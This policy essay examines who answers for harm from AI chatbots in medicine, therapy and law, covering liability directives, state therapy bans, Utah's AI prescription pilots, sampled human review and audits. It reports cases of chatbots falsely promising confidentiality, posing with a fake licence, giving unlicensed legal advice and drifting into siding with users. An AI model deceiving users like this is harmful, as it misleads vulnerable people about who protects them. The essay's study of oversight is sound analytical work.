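When consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist, Jones writes, it also made a promise: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." On Hawley's account of trust, nobody let down a user who believed this, since neither the company nor any person had made that commitment.

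Meanwhile, the people who had run the company had left. The founders were back at Google, and Karandeep Anand, whom the company hired as chief executive in 2025 partly to improve its reputation for safety, joined Disney the month before the bankruptcy. By contrast, if a surgeon's hospital closes, the medical board can still take away his licence, and the record of what he did goes with him to his next job. Personal accountability can therefore outlast a company, although a surgeon could never pay as much as a solvent hospital.

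The attorneys general have asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. This remedy doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay. Jones notes that they cite cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, secured orders to destroy models built from improperly obtained data. One such order, in 2022, covered children's data collected by Kurbo, a weight-loss programme. If the judge agreed, the buyer could not avoid the exclusion by buying the platform under a new name.

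### Europe's rule for defective software

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive will make it easier to sue software companies. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The damage can include medically recognised harm to her mental health.

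Most patients would find it almost impossible to prove a defect in a language model, so the directive helps them in two ways. If a patient's claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the patient shows that they are likely. The company then has to rebut the presumption. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce. A hospital may count as the manufacturer if it presents a chatbot as its own product by putting its name on it.

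It is not clear how far this covers bad advice. The directive's preamble excludes information as such, like the contents of an e-book. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed it and had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A company could argue that its chatbot's advice about a wound is like the horseradish column, and a patient could answer that the advice came from faulty software. The patient's argument seems better, because a newspaper doesn't write a new column for each reader, but courts have yet to settle the question.

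If courts agree with the patient, the directive provides most of the elements of accountability at the company level. Victims can identify a manufacturer that controls updates and must disclose evidence and pay compensation. A distributor that cannot name the manufacturer within a month can be liable itself. Users see none of this until something goes wrong. The directive also leaves the Character.AI problem largely unsolved, because it allows EU countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies but does not require them to.

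### Therapy with a licence

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Nevada and Illinois acted first, in the summer of 2025.

Under Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, only licensed professionals may conduct therapy offered to the public. A professional may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but remains fully responsible for what it produces. If AI drafts a treatment plan or a recommendation, she must review and approve it. Before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session, she must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get the client's consent. The AI may not make therapeutic decisions by itself, detect clients' emotions or talk to them as a therapist would. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

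Nevada's law is similar. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they must check its output themselves, and breaking the rules is professional misconduct. A company that presents its AI as capable of providing mental health care can owe up to $15,000 per violation.

These laws supply all four parts of accountability by keeping the chatbot away from the client. She can see most of that accountability, because she knows her therapist's name and can complain to the licensing board. Illinois has in effect decided that supervision after the event isn't good enough for therapy, so a therapist there could not supervise a chatbot as the surgeon does, by reading its transcripts the next morning.

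The laws may also miss most of the conversations that worry people. The Illinois Act regulates those who offer therapy, so it arguably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot whose maker doesn't offer it, even if a user tells the chatbot about her panic attacks every evening. Most chatbot users in the Mental Health UK poll already relied on general-purpose chatbots, and a ban on specialised apps could send more people to them.

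California has instead targeted false credentials. Since January 2026, its law has banned AI systems from using terms that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice, whether in advertising or in conversation. Each use is a separate violation, and the licensing boards can enforce the rule. Pennsylvania, by contrast, had to rely on its older medical licensing law against Emilie. The California law removes a misleading cue but does not make anyone accountable for the advice.

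In August, Ibarra (2026) reported in *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* that a California bill, SB 903, would ban advertising chatbots as therapy and add rules for AI in formal health care. Ruder's November list did not include California, so either the bill had not become law or Ruder did not count it as a ban.

### An overseer whom patients never meet

The EU's AI Act also requires an organisation that deploys a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies, who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The system must be designed so that they can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it. A deployer that neglects its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

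The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed this year to postpone it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A chatbot that advises surgical patients about their wounds would probably count as a medical device, so a European hospital would have until 2028 to comply. Most general-purpose chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act and would need no overseer.

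The AI Act almost reverses the English scheme for named GPs. The NHS gave patients a doctor's name but gave the doctor little authority, while the AI Act gives the overseer authority but does not require the hospital to tell patients who the overseer is. The fine falls on the hospital, which protects the overseer somewhat, though nothing stops the hospital from blaming or dismissing him. If named people usually fall short because they lack power, the European scheme should do more for patients, even those who don't know it exists.

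### Legal advice from nobody

American states let anyone explain the law in general terms, but only a licensed lawyer may apply it to a particular person's situation. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, tested whether chatbots stay within this limit. They collected 65 court decisions about people accused of practising law without a licence, in areas such as immigration, foreclosure and family law. They turned each decision into a conversation in which a user describes the victim's situation and then makes three requests for the kind of help the court had considered, such as drafting a court filing. They ran each conversation several times on 23 models from 2023 to 2026 and collected 26,910 answers.

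By their count, 58.4% of the answers crossed the line, ranging from 20.3% for one of Meta's Llama models to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models crossed it more often. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, did so 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. No court or bar association moved the line between the two releases, but Anthropic dropped legal advice as a hazard from the published principles that guide its models. That change may not explain the whole gap, because the models differ in other ways.

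Escher and colleagues wrote the requests to elicit legal advice, so the 58.4% does not estimate how often chatbots give it in ordinary use. Another model did the labelling, and it agreed with the two human annotators less than they agreed with each other.

About 81% of the answers suggested seeing a lawyer or a legal aid organisation. That share seems to have fallen in newer models, though the trend could be chance. The drop within a conversation was more consistent. In 22 of the 23 models, referrals were rarer after the second request than after the first.

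Four practising lawyers each read ten of the conversations and were unimpressed. One noted that the chatbots never asked people in car accidents about neurological injuries, which clients often fail to mention because they are thinking about their broken bones. One chatbot recommended threatening an insurer with a complaint to the regulator, which the lawyer thought could count as extortion. Lawyers have an interest in finding fault with a free competitor, and Escher and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers make more of the complaints about unlicensed practice than consumers do. The study also did not compare using a chatbot with having no help. But failing to ask about such injuries is the sort of mistake a competent lawyer is supposed to prevent.

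A lawyer owes her client duties of competence, loyalty and confidentiality. If she breaches them, the bar can suspend her and the client can sue her for malpractice. A chatbot's user has none of these protections. Even a human without a licence generally can't be sued for legal malpractice, because there is no lawyer-client relationship, although the state can fine or jail him for unlicensed practice.

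The issue in *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI* is whether that last sanction can apply to a chatbot's maker. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case because ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool". Air Canada, by contrast, tried to avoid liability by treating its chatbot as if it were a person. OpenAI's is the better argument, and accepting it would not rule out every other claim, such as one for negligence or under consumer protection law. But lawmakers have given up this kind of accountability before. In 1999 a federal court found that a program called Quicken Family Lawyer was practising law in Texas, and the state legislature responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer.

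Confidentiality may be the most serious loss, because the user gives it up before anyone has made a mistake. One immigration lawyer in the study objected to a chatbot that asked about visa overstays and arrests. A woman who tells her lawyer that she overstayed her visa can expect the lawyer to keep it secret. If she tells a chatbot, a company has a record of it, which a court may order the company to hand over or the company may sell in bankruptcy.

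## What happens to one person's responsibility as users multiply?

The surgeon has promised to read his chatbot's overnight transcripts by eight each morning, but he can keep that promise only if he has few enough patients. Suppose each patient gets five answers a day and he needs 20 seconds to check each one. Checking the answers for 40 patients would take him a little over an hour a day. For a thousand patients it would take about 28 hours, and to finish in one hour he would have to check each answer in 0.7 seconds. A million patients would require about 28,000 hours of checking a day, or some 4,600 reviewers working six hours each.

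Software usually gets cheaper per user as more people use it, but human review doesn't. Every new patient adds 100 seconds to a reviewer's day. At $60 an hour, that comes to about $50 a month for each patient, which few people would pay for a chatbot.

The number of answers matters more than the number of users, though. The 318 people who sent messages to CataractBot during its 24-week deployment sent about six each. Checking the answers for a million such patients a year would take about 35,000 hours, or 23 full-time reviewers. A large hospital group could afford that, although the checking might be slow. CataractBot's staff took 160 minutes on average to check about a dozen messages a day, because they fitted the checking around their other work. Checking every answer is infeasible mainly for services that people use every day, such as companions and mental health apps.

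### What a sample can find

The surgeon could instead read a random sample, which works well for common faults. Suppose 5% of the chatbot's answers are inaccurate. If he reads 1,000 answers, he will find about 50 inaccurate ones, and he can be fairly confident that the true rate is between 3.6% and 6.4%. That range is almost the same whether the chatbot gave 50,000 answers that day or five million. If an update doubled the error rate, he would almost certainly see it in his next sample.

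Rare harm is much harder to find. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, the chance that a sample of n answers contains no harmful ones is 0.9999ⁿ. He would therefore have to read about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful answer, which would take him 28 six-hour days. A service with a million users gives five million answers a day, and about 500 of them would be harmful. In those 28 days it would give about 14,000 harmful answers.

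Reading a harmful answer also helps the patient who received it only if the surgeon reads it in time. If he reads 1,080 of five million answers a day, his chance of reading any particular one is about one in 4,600. The sample would help the woman with the leaking dressing only if he had already found the same fault in someone else's transcript and fixed it.

The same arithmetic applies to small studies that find no problems. If something has not happened in a certain number of cases, its true rate could plausibly be as high as three divided by that number. In Brodeur and colleagues' test of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE, seven doctors took turns watching 100 conversations live and never had to stop one. This is reassuring, but the true rate at which a doctor would need to stop a conversation could still be nearly 3%.

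### 350,000 coaching conversations

Reviewers can do better than a random sample if something points them to the conversations most likely to have gone wrong. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) describe how Grow Therapy does this. The company connects American patients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians and offers clients an AI coach between therapy sessions. Clients had 352,649 conversations with the coach over about ten months.

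Scult and colleagues decided against having clinicians review every output. They argue that this review would defeat much of the purpose of a coach available between sessions and outside office hours, that there aren't enough clinicians, and that reviewers would miss the serious errors anyway because their attention would fade.

Reading every conversation is more feasible than the argument about numbers suggests. The coach has about 1,160 conversations a day. At two minutes each, reading them all would take about 39 hours, a day's work for six or seven people. Scult and colleagues also report that more than half of the company's clinicians have at least one client who uses the coach. If those clinicians read their own clients' conversations, each would read fewer than three a month on average and would know the person they were reading about. Reading conversations afterwards would not slow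 the coach down either. The company lets therapists see their clients' conversations, but Scult and colleagues don't report how many look. Their case against reading everything therefore depends mostly on attention, at least at the coach's present size.

The oversight they built has three layers. Before anyone uses a new version, psychologists write instructions that tell the model to act as a coach and not to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis. The company then tests it in simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals taking higher doses of a prescribed drug. Staff and an outside security firm also try to trick the coach into breaking its rules.

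During each conversation, a separate language model checks the client's messages for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence at home or a medical emergency. If the signs are mild, the coach asks whether the client is safe and suggests support. If they are serious, the software pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line number and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether the client can keep using the coach.

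Afterwards, another model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety. Psychologists and social workers read some of the conversations, giving priority to those that set off the safety system. They read low-scoring and unusually long ones at higher rates, and a random sample of the rest.

The clinicians found at least two faults. The safety system was sending people who described panic-like symptoms to crisis services when they didn't need them, so the company adjusted its threshold. The coach was also taking clients' side in their quarrels instead of helping them think about their own part. The model had been drawing on so much of the earlier conversation that it gradually adopted the client's view, so the company shortened its memory. Scult and colleagues say later checks showed improvement on both. A reviewer who approved one reply at a time might well have missed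 the second fault, because each reply could look kind and reasonable by itself. This is a good reason to read some conversations in full.

The automated scores helped the clinicians choose what to read. Clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations the software had flagged as in those it hadn't. But most of the poor conversations can still go unread. With a fourfold difference, the flagged conversations contain about 31% of the poor ones if the software flags one conversation in ten, and half if it flags one in five. Scult and colleagues don't report what share the software flagged, how many conversations clinicians read, or how many of those were poor.

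Three of the paper's five authors work for Grow Therapy, one advises the company, and one works with it on research. The company saves money if its customers and regulators accept that nobody needs to read everything. The paper is a useful account of how to organise oversight, but it is weak evidence that clients are as safe as they would be with closer review.

### Watching for rare mistakes

Scult and colleagues write that even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. They cite *Researches on the Measurement of Human Performance*, a 1950 report by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. For up to two hours, his volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps. They had to respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, and they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

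The half-hour limit for watching a dial may not apply to a doctor reading transcripts, because patients ask different things and he can take a break whenever he likes. The rarity of mistakes is a more serious problem. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads for six hours a day will come across a harmful one about every nine working days. After eight days of approving everything, he will probably find it easy to approve the next answer too. Better software makes this worse, because harmful answers become even rarer. The eye surgeons who edited GPT-4o's drafts let through advice they would not have given themselves, and they were reading far fewer answers.

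Hiring more people would not solve this. If 4,600 reviewers read all five million answers and caught 60% of the harmful ones, about 200 harmful answers a day would still reach users. That is much better than 500, but users who had heard that a human checks everything would probably expect none.

Sending reviewers the flagged conversations saves time and helps them pay attention, since someone who finds a problem in every fifth conversation has a reason to stay alert. A company could also mix known bad answers into the conversations and count how many each reviewer catches, as airports do by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans. It would then know how well its human checks work, which few services could say now.

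### A doctor for every conversation

Some services have had doctors supervise every conversation. The clearest example is Mo, the assistant that the French insurer Alan added to its medical chat. Lizée and colleagues report that over three weeks, the supervising doctors rated 1,265 of Mo's messages, judged 45 of them poor and hid three. The doctors judged none of the 298 completed conversations dangerous overall, although one contained potentially dangerous inaccuracies.

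Even under this system, doctors did not approve messages in advance. They had 15 minutes to rate each one, but Mo typically replied in about 12 seconds and patients in about a minute, so a patient could exchange ten messages with Mo before a doctor had to look at the first. The rule that a doctor had to speak to the patient at the end of the conversation was probably better protection, because the patient might not yet have acted on the advice.

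Alan could do this because it already employed the doctors. Its staff handled more than 58,000 medical chats in the first nine months of 2024, about 210 a day, and without Mo the doctors would have had to write the replies themselves. Reviewing Mo's messages replaced some of that typing. Mo also left 41% of conversations to people, including those with signs of mental distress. Lizée and colleagues list the effect on doctors' workload as a question for future research, so it is not clear that the arrangement saved any time. They also acknowledge that their sample may be too small to reveal rare but serious harms; 298 conversations without a serious harm are compatible with a rate of one in every hundred.

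Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, was the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). Staff monitored every response during the trial, so the results reflect the chatbot and its monitors together. If a company sold Therabot without the monitors, it could not rely on the trial to show that the chatbot was safe.

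### Utah's shrinking reviews

Utah is trying to move in stages from close review of AI prescriptions to sampling. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules while a company tests an AI system. One company, Doctronic, is using its chatbot to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs (Stanford Health Policy, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). In October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began using AI to issue new prescriptions for acne. Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and Nolla's are in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

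| What doctors do | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two doctors on each |
| Review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Review a sample afterwards | 5–10% of renewals each month | 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

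Nolla can move to its next stage only if its AI agrees with the doctors 95% of the time, no patient has a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing. These requirements are sensible, but a company could meet the first two by luck. If the AI caused a serious adverse event in one patient in 200, it would have a 61% chance of getting through its first 100 patients without one. An AI that agreed with doctors only 93% of the time in the long run would have about a 29% chance of reaching 95% among 100 patients. Passing by luck matters less for acne than for most illnesses because acne treatment carries little risk, which is partly why Nolla chose it. But Doctronic's list of drugs includes apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding.

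It is also odd that the last stage sets its sample as a percentage of renewals. If Doctronic renewed 500 prescriptions a month, a 5% sample would be 25. An error that affected one renewal in 100 would be missing from that sample in 78% of months. If it renewed 500,000 a month, doctors would have to read 25,000, far more than they would need to measure a common error. Utah could instead set the number of reviews based on how rare a harm it wants to detect.

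Doctors on Utah's medical licensing board objected while Doctronic was still in the first stage. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members signed a letter recommending the pilot's immediate suspension. They worried that the AI would authorise refills without enough clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a licensed physician still reviewed every renewal. That was a good answer for the pilot as it was then running, but the agreement includes a plan to end those reviews. The board only advises the department, so it could not stop the pilot.

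Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, made a similar objection in May. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) cites medical scholars' concern that such pilots create a path to human review that is "episodic rather than continuous". That describes the plan accurately, but episodic review is not necessarily worse. Checking every renewal does not help a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets because her doctor has no appointments for a month.

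There is not much evidence yet. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months, all of Doctronic's prescription renewals still needed a licensed practitioner's authorisation. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with the supervising clinicians as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because Doctronic was not due to measure most of them until later phases.

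### Vouching for a process

A doctor who approves one of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions has looked at the case and is vouching that the treatment is right. By the last stage, no doctor will have looked at about nine in ten prescriptions. If a doctor vouches for those at all, she is vouching for the process that produced them, including the tests, the rules for referring difficult cases to a person, and the monthly sample.

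The same thing happens to any steward whose service grows, and it changes what others can fairly blame the steward for. Even an excellent chatbot that gave one harmful answer in a million would give a million users about five a day. If the surgeon had to answer to the medical board for each one, hearings would take up all his time, and no sensible surgeon would agree to be the steward. He would be a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures he had little power to prevent. The board would have to ask instead whether he had chosen good tests, read his samples and acted on what he found. British regulators already ask something similar when they judge whether a bank's senior manager took "reasonable steps".

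Having more users also changes what could make patients' trust warranted. If the surgeon reads every answer and the model gets worse, he will see the worse answers the next morning. If he reads 1,000 out of five million, patients depend on whether his samples and tests would reveal the decline. Their trust can still be warranted, but it now depends mostly on the tests, and he contributes by making sure that somebody runs them properly and acts on the results.

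The tests therefore have to resemble the job. When Doctronic applied to Utah, it cited a study, co-written by its chief executive, of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI and the clinicians agreed on the leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and on treatment in 99.2%. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from noticing that a patient should stop a drug they have taken for three years. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, from a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, includes an argument that passing a medical exam no longer shows that an AI is ready to practise. A model can do well on exam questions and still invent facts, flatter patients or behave unpredictably with real people.

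The first stage of the Utah pilot is a better test than either, because doctors judge the AI on the real task. But they review decisions the AI has already made, so a high rate of agreement may partly reflect how readily they go along with it. This stage covers only 250 patients, so Doctronic could have some doctors decide before they see the AI's decision.

Judging a service also takes different skills from judging a single answer. The surgeon can recognise a bad answer about a leaking dressing in seconds, but to judge a service that gives five million answers a day, he would need to know how to design a test, how large a sample to draw, and what an update from the model's maker might have changed. A patient who trusts the service because the surgeon is good at surgery may be right about his surgical skill, but that isn't the skill needed to judge the service.

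### Which one does the name cover?

Patients who see a doctor's name next to a chatbot may not know whether the doctor is vouching for the answer they received or for the process behind it. On Alan's service they probably do know, because a doctor speaks to them at the end of the conversation and confirms having supervised it. On most larger services, no doctor does this.

Doctronic's agreement shows that a named doctor may bear little responsibility for a prescription. In it, the state's licensing division agrees not to enforce certain rules, including those on unprofessional conduct, against a provider who relies on the AI to renew a prescription "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. This may not protect a doctor who reviewed the renewal, since that doctor has arguably done more than serve as the named prescriber. But when the pilot reaches its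 sampling stage, most prescriptions could carry the name of a doctor who has never seen the case and whom the division has agreed not to discipline for it.

This is fair to the doctor, who should not lose a licence over a decision made by somebody else's software, but it misleads a patient who sees the name on the bottle and assumes it means what it always has. She could still sue Doctronic, because the agreement leaves her legal remedies against the company intact and makes it fully responsible for monitoring the system. Nolla's agreement is more explicit about liability. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming its legal liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. In both pilots, the company is responsible for the process, and patients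 can learn very little from the doctor's name about who is responsible.

Before renewing a prescription, Doctronic must give the patient its name and contact details and tell her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data, and where she can complain. These disclosures don't include whether a doctor will read her request before the prescription goes out, afterwards, or not at all. One of the first 250 patients and someone who signs up a year later could read the same notice but get very different amounts of human checking. Pharmacists are better informed, because Doctronic must label the AI's renewals for them.

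Grow Therapy's clients may be in a similar position. Scult and colleagues say that clients appreciate the benefits of a supervised tool over a general-purpose chatbot, but they present no data on what clients think "supervised" means. A client could easily assume that her therapist reads what she types, when her therapist can read it but may never have done so. She might then mention something alarming in passing and expect her therapist to bring it up at their next session, but if the safety system missed it, perhaps nobody would.

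Researchers could test this cheaply by showing patients the same chatbot answer with one of two lines beneath it, saying either that the surgeon reads every answer or that he is responsible for the service. They could then ask patients how likely it is that he has read this one. If the estimates were much the same for both lines, the name would mislead patients at any service too large for him to read every answer. The hospital could prevent that by writing, "Our surgeon checks 1,000 of these answers a week, but he has probably not read yours." Some patients would then trust the chatbot less, and a few might ring the ward at two in the morning instead.

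## What can stand behind a service too large for one person?

If a hospital admits that its surgeon has probably not read a patient's answer, it should be able to say what protects the patient instead. Governments and scholars have suggested officers with legal duties, duties for the company itself, outside inspectors, and software that checks other software. Each of these supplies some of the four parts of accountability, though users may never see it.

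### India's named officers

India has tried naming people at services with millions of users. Since 2021 every online "intermediary" (roughly, any service that carries its users' content) has had to publish a grievance officer's name and contact details. According to IAPP's *Information Technology Rules 2021 suggest big changes for Big Tech in India*, the officer had 24 hours to acknowledge a complaint and 15 days to resolve it. In February 2026 the government cut the 15 days to seven. Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* reports that platforms must now act on some kinds of content within two hours instead of 24.

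Platforms with more than five million registered Indian users must also appoint a chief compliance officer, a senior employee who lives in India. This officer is liable in legal proceedings over users' content if he fails to make the company exercise due diligence (Indian Kanoon, *Section 4(1)(a) in Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)*, 2021). *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India* (2025), a book chapter, notes that he is the only officer who can be personally liable, and only after a hearing.

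The rules concern posts that users write, so a chatbot that writes its own answers may fall outside them. But they show what naming someone can achieve at this size. If one in 1,000 users of a platform with five million complains each month, the grievance officer receives 5,000 complaints and cannot read them all, so the name stands for a department. The officer users can reach also has little to lose personally, and most users have no reason to know about the officer who could face prosecution.

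There is little evidence that the rules improve how platforms treat people. The main penalty for breaking them is losing "safe harbour", a platform's immunity from liability for what its users post. Losing it matters only if somebody then sues over unlawful content and wins, and the chapter reports that no platform had definitively lost such a case. When Google faced a criminal defamation complaint in 2008, the courts took more than a decade to decide that the case should go to trial.

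The rules also require large platforms to warn a user before removing a post under the platform's own terms, and to hear the user's objection. The chapter found no evidence that platforms were doing this after more than a year. They have little reason to, because the immunity covers content a platform hosts, and a platform no longer hosts a post it has removed.

The most useful part of the scheme may be the appeal. A user who dislikes a grievance officer's decision, or hears nothing for 30 days, can go to the government's Grievance Appellate Committee. By January 2025 it had resolved 2,081 appeals and given relief in 980, or 47%, according to India Bureaucracy's *Grievance Appellate Committee workshop organised by MeitY to enhance grievance redressal framework* (2025), which reprints the government's announcement. The 47% is not the officers' overall error rate, because people with weak complaints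 are less likely to appeal. The appeals are also very few compared with the millions of decisions that platforms make every day, but 980 users got relief they would not have had if the process had ended with the officer.

### When the officer becomes a hostage

A government that can punish a named employee can use her to control the company. Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative, which promotes free expression online, called laws that require internet firms to have local employees "hostage-taking laws", according to Techdirt's *Governments Around The World Want To Require Local Employees Of Internet Firms*. He worried that governments could detain these employees when a platform refused their orders.

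JURIST's *India state high court dismisses Twitter petition against central government blocking orders* (2023) reports that India's technology ministry made a threat of this kind against Twitter, warning that its chief compliance officer could face criminal proceedings if the company did not comply with a series of blocking orders. Twitter challenged the orders in court in 2022, lost a year later and had to pay five million rupees. Shortly before the ruling, a former Twitter chief executive claimed that India had threatened to raid employees' homes, which a minister called a lie.

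*Beyond Safe Harbor*, by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, argues that platforms will delete lawful posts rather than put their staff at risk. That seems likely but is hard to measure. X (formerly Twitter) said it had complied with 26,641 of the 29,118 removal requests it received from the Indian government in the first half of 2025, according to BOOM's *X Corp Appeals Karnataka HC Again, Cites 91% Compliance Rate*. X was trying to show a court how cooperative it was, and we can't tell from the figure how many of the posts were lawful or whether anyone feared prison.

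Governments can also coerce a company without having anyone to arrest. Carnegie Endowment (2024) attributes the Indian government's leverage to the size of India's market as well as the government's sweeping legal powers. According to PBS's *India internet law adds to fears over online speech, privacy*, social media companies in Turkey accepted a broad content-removal law only after fines and threats to their advertising revenue. Still, the threat of prison for a named officer is presumably more frightening than a fine.

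The danger grows if the officer's duties are open-ended. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the ministry was considering a rule that would require platforms to follow its advisories and guidelines or risk legal action. A compliance officer might then have to answer for the platform's compliance with instructions the ministry had issued that same day.

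A hospital's chatbot could attract similar pressure. A health minister might want it to stop discussing abortion, or want to know who had asked about it. The surgeon is safer if the body that can discipline him is separate from anyone who wants to control what the chatbot says, so a medical board that could strike him off for neglecting the transcripts would be better than the minister's own department. Patients should also learn of any government order that changes their answers. India's ministry took a step towards this on 2 December, when it asked platforms to show users the takedown notices that affect them, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The request leaves out blocking orders like those Twitter fought.

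### A duty of loyalty

The law could instead place a duty on the company. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes holding conversational agents to the standard of a fiduciary, someone legally required to act in the interests of a person who depends on them. Lawyers, doctors and investment advisers already have this duty. Erickson argues that a chatbot designed to seem like an attentive adviser invites the same dependence as a human adviser, while accepting that a hammer owes nobody loyalty. In practice, the duty would fall on the companies that design and deploy the chatbot.

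Under this rule, a chatbot whose maker was funded by payday lenders could not give advice about business loans without disclosing that funding. The maker could not tune the chatbot to prolong conversations when this harmed users' mental health, or sell what users had told it in ways that hurt them. It would need a user's explicit permission to share private information with a third party, except in extraordinary circumstances such as a criminal investigation. Character.AI probably could not have sold its users' conversations unless a court decided that bankruptcy was an extraordinary circumstance.

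The duty would not forbid honest mistakes. If the hospital's chatbot sent the woman with the leaking dressing back to bed because its model was poor at assessing wounds, the hospital might have been careless but not disloyal. The duty also would not require a chatbot to refuse every risky request. It could answer a question about vaping and mention the risks, though Erickson concedes that the line between protecting users and overruling them is hard to draw.

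On Hawley's account of trust, a fiduciary duty would make a company a proper thing to trust, because it would give the company an obligation it could betray. The company would also have the authority to meet that obligation. Users would see part of this arrangement whenever the chatbot disclosed a conflict of interest.

Enforcing the duty is the difficult part. Erickson points out that human fiduciaries can face lawsuits and heavy financial penalties, but a chatbot's user would rarely know that she had grounds to sue. Suppose a hospital wants fewer patients in its emergency department and tunes the chatbot to send 6% of borderline cases there instead of 10%. Each patient would see a polite, plausible answer, but someone who put the same 1,000 borderline cases to the chatbot before and after the change would see referrals fall from about 100 to about 60. The duty therefore needs an enforcer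 who can run such tests, or at least demand the results.

### Audits and certificates

Some governments have begun to require outside inspection. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of the largest developers of advanced AI, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits would not necessarily cover a hospital that puts one of the developers' models on its website.

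An audit's value depends on what the auditor examines. If she only confirms that a company followed its own procedures, the audit could become a formality, as Britain's annual certification of bank staff did. She learns more by questioning the chatbot, especially if she chooses her questions well.

Suppose the chatbot mishandles 5% of questions about leaking wounds, and one question in 500 is about a leaking wound. The fault then appears in one answer in 10,000, and the surgeon would need to read random answers for 28 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it. An auditor could have the same chance in an afternoon by asking 60 questions about leaking wounds, but only if she thinks to ask about them.

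Auditors paid by the companies they audit have a conflict of interest, as Shapiro saw in the firms that charged companies to rate their bonds. A regulator could reduce this conflict by choosing the auditor and billing the company. Audits also go out of date, so an audit in March is poor evidence about a model that the hospital installs in April.

A certificate makes the audit visible to patients. In the American survey about a rash, people preferred visits whose AI had one. But a badge is as easy to fake as the licence number that "Emilie" gave, so it should link to an entry on the certifier's own list, as a pharmacist's number does. It should also lapse when the model changes, until someone has tested the new one. A certifier can provide most of accountability, because it can explain its standards, withdraw its badge and drive customers away from the company, but it cannot tell the woman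 why she got that particular answer.

### What a premium could reveal

Patients can learn something about a small service from the surgeon's signature, because he loses income and standing if the service fails. But he has only one licence to lose, whether he has 40 patients or a million. An insurer has more to lose as the service grows, because it has to pay each valid claim.

Imagine two chatbots with a million users each. The careful one seriously harms ten users a year and the careless one harms 100. Each victim who claims receives $200,000, and the insurer adds 25% for its costs and profit.

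| Annual premium per user | Careful chatbot | Careless chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Every victim claims | $2.50 | $25.00 |
| One victim in five claims | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| Every victim claims, but the policy pays at most $5 million a year | $2.50 | $6.25 |

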